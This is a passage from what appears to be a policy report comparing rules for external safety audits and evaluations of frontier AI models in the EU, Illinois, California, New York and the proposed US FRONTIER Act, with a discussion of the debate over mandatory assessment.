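| Agreements with the American and British institutes | Participating developers' models | Government staff | Before and after release | By agreement | The developer decides |

### The European code

The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Appendix 3.5, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The results feed into a risk assessment that the company must complete before it puts the model on the market.

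The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The first exception makes sense for a small update, but similarity is hard to judge. The comparison includes benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Two models can match on one test and differ widely on another, as Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did on DNA screening and hacking.

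The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator addresses a real shortage of evaluators. It could also reward a company for asking late or offering poor terms, since good evaluators would be more likely to refuse. How much this matters depends on what regulators accept as a reasonable effort to find one.

The code is more specific about access than most pledges. The Future of Life Institute's examples include a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. These are only examples of "adequate" access, so a signatory could argue that less access was enough for a particular model.

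The code is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to a statement by the chairs who led its drafting, published by the Future of Life Institute. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's obligations, which include evaluating its model, but can try to show compliance in another way. NPR therefore describes outside evaluation under the Act as a recommendation. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI signed the safety chapter, according to a Commission page quoted by AI for Less Suffering.

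The AI Act obligations behind the code are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. An outside evaluator can do neither, though its findings could give the Commission a reason to act.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

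Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

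The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law. That section requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue transparency reports at release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The auditor therefore does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. The developer sets its own risk thresholds and can loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

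The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It does not mention staff interviews or direct access to models. The developer can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises. A determined auditor might still get records as detailed as those in an AAL-2 audit, but the law does not require the auditor to rerun any tests.

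The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that affects security, but must describe and justify each redaction. State officials also receive a redacted copy and have no clear legal right to demand the full one, so they may struggle to tell whether the developer has removed too much.

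A critical report carries no automatic penalty. If it shows that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The law protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the outside auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, this gap could discourage employees from telling an auditor about missing records.

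### Disclosure in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with a large amount of computing power and requires more detail from those with revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). These larger companies must explain in their safety frameworks their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved.

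A developer could comply with SB 53 by disclosing that outsiders did very little. Even that disclosure helps customers and journalists compare companies. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance, which should make a false account riskier than when such reports were voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act now follows much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The legislature originally passed it with an audit requirement similar to Illinois's. That requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

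### Independent verification organisations

An ordinary audit law requires a developer to hire a competent assessor. Under the independent verification organisation (IVO) model, the government also decides who is competent. CNBC reports that the non-profit Fathom introduced a version of this model in June 2025. A prospective verifier shows the government how it would measure risk and avoid conflicts of interest, and receives a licence if the plan is good enough. The verifier then assesses developers, and the government can withdraw the licence if the work is poor.

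Under the licensing model, verifiers can update their tests without waiting for new legislation. They also have a reason to resist pressure from developers, because a lenient verifier could lose its licence. That threat works only if officials know enough to recognise bad work. If developers can choose among several licensed verifiers, they can still look for the most lenient one.

California adopted part of this model on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, according to the final text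 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers and decertify models that fell short, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission for AI safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law does neither. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited, but the audit does not settle the case.

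The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits, which SB 813 defines as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Purely voluntary safety tests therefore might not require a registered auditor.

Under AB 1405, auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it. This is stricter than AEF-1, which relies on disclosure. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest includes only the ban during the audit and a general rule against relationships that could impair independence.

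Other states are moving more slowly. A new Virginia law, SB 384, orders a study of whether IVOs would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had not become law by early December. It would require a yearly compliance audit of large developers, much like the one in Illinois, but would explicitly give auditors access to staff and systems. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to assess them continuously.

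The IVO would have a harder job than a compliance auditor because it would have to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can reliably calculate either. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result but still reach different conclusions because one expected greater benefits.

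The bill is much stronger on access and reporting. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and the IVO would report any important limit on its access. Each report would go to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not edit what officials saw. Officials could also review any redactions they thought were too broad in the public version.

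After an assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate, and the developer would have to pass that opinion on to the government. If the IVO found that an earlier reassuring conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to issue a new report. This requirement would deal with much of the problem of outdated findings.

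Developers would still choose their own IVOs, but the Commerce Department could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended a good enough fix.

The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would also cover carelessness, so the main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing a licence.

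The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after it licensed the first IVO able to take a client. Even if the department met its deadline and issued that licence the same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill's enactment. It would never begin if no qualified organisation applied for a licence.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits. It would probably override the Illinois audit requirement, although lawyers could argue over whether an existing duty counts as "new". SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

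### Pledges and government agreements

President Trump presented the White House accord on 29 September 2026 and called it "morally binding", according to CNBC. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the one-page document. It leaves each company responsible for developing its technology safely and has no enforcement mechanism. Each company pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it could meet that pledge by hiring one for a narrow project and ignoring the result.

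Developers' own safety frameworks are also flexible about outside assessment. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", in a passage quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Google DeepMind's includes external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible".

This wording will matter more once compliance audits begin. If a developer decides that outside testing is not appropriate for a new model because the launch is urgent, an auditor in Illinois might have to report full compliance, because the framework lets the developer decide what is appropriate. An auditor could check a firmer promise, such as an outside test of every model that reaches a given threshold. But the developer could also be fined for breaking that promise, which gives companies a reason to keep their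 promises vague.

The American and British governments test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar voluntary access, which it used to test Astra before launch. Under these arrangements, the institutes can advise a developer but not overrule it. CAISI's position is also less secure than that of an agency created by law. A commerce secretary set it up, and an earlier draft of the federal legislation would have given it a legal basis, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

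### Can an assessor delay a release?

An assessor cannot order a delay under any of these instruments, but they differ in who has to respond to a warning. Suppose an outside assessor finds a reliable way past a model's biological safeguards ten days before launch.

If the developer has signed the EU code, it must take the finding into account and may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, a judgement the Commission can challenge. In California, the developer could launch on schedule and summarise its risk assessment in a transparency report the same day. In Illinois, an auditor might establish months later that the launch broke the developer's framework. The White House accord would leave the decision entirely to the developer.

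The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving an assessor real influence over a launch. If an assessor serving as the developer's IVO concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. After that, the secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it if the risk remained.

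Breaking such an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The secretary could also reject the IVO's warning. This division of work is sensible because a private firm should not have the final say over a product worth billions of dollars, but it would make the outcome depend partly on politics.

The government has already affected releases by other means, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026. Under the bill, federal officials could use only its procedure to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers clearer rules and a right to a hearing, but leave officials with somewhat less freedom to improvise.

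### The debate over mandatory assessment

The best argument for requiring outside assessment by law is that assessors have too little bargaining power. SecureBio, for example, could not even insist on the time it had been promised with Astra. A legal minimum would let an assessor ask for enough time without worrying that the developer would hire someone less demanding. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois audit does not meet that standard, because it has no minimum length and need not include any testing of models.

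A mandate would also put rivals on more equal terms. Today, a company that invites scrutiny bears the cost and risks embarrassment, while a competitor can avoid both. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "we prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level", as CNBC reports. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed both California bills. These companies also have commercial reasons for their support, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones and a federal law could spare them stricter state rules.

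A Fathom staff member argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on big developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. Fathom has a stake in the outcome, since it helped draft the FRONTIER Act and has promoted IVOs for years, but the evidence from Gujarat supports its concern about auditors whom the client chooses and pays.

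Opponents and sceptics say the methods are immature. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If a law required a particular test, companies might keep running it long after it had stopped being useful. These concerns are a good reason to let assessors choose the tests and to update the rules often, but a weaker reason to let developers refuse access, because assessors need access to improve their methods.

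The shortage of assessors is a more immediate problem. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now", and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But the workload may be manageable at first. Apollo's project at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years. Assessments of that size for ten developers would take about 20 person-years annually, and the field has a few hundred people. It would be harder to find enough people who understand how frontier models are trained and have no close ties to the company they assess.

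A mandate could also turn assessment into box-ticking. Companies might write frameworks that are easy to follow, hire auditors who check only the paperwork, and advertise the result as proof of safety. Keller Scholl's comparison with credit rating agencies is a warning of this kind. The Illinois law is vulnerable to box-ticking, but would be less so if auditors also had to say whether a framework's promises were too vague to break.

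Trade groups raised other objections to SB 315, over liability, unclear standards and its possible effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Critics of the draft behind the FRONTIER Act objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. The concern about standards has merit, since SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted practices that barely exist for frontier AI. The revenue thresholds partly address the open-source concern by exempting small developers from the audits.

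Opponents also fear that mandatory assessment would slow the industry. CNBC describes Trump as unwilling to impede the growth of an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. A yearly audit should cause little delay, because it does not have to finish before any particular launch. Mandatory testing before release could cause more delay, but testers could reduce it by starting with earlier checkpoints. A law could allow this by requiring developers to give notice well before a planned launch, but none of the American state laws requires such notice.
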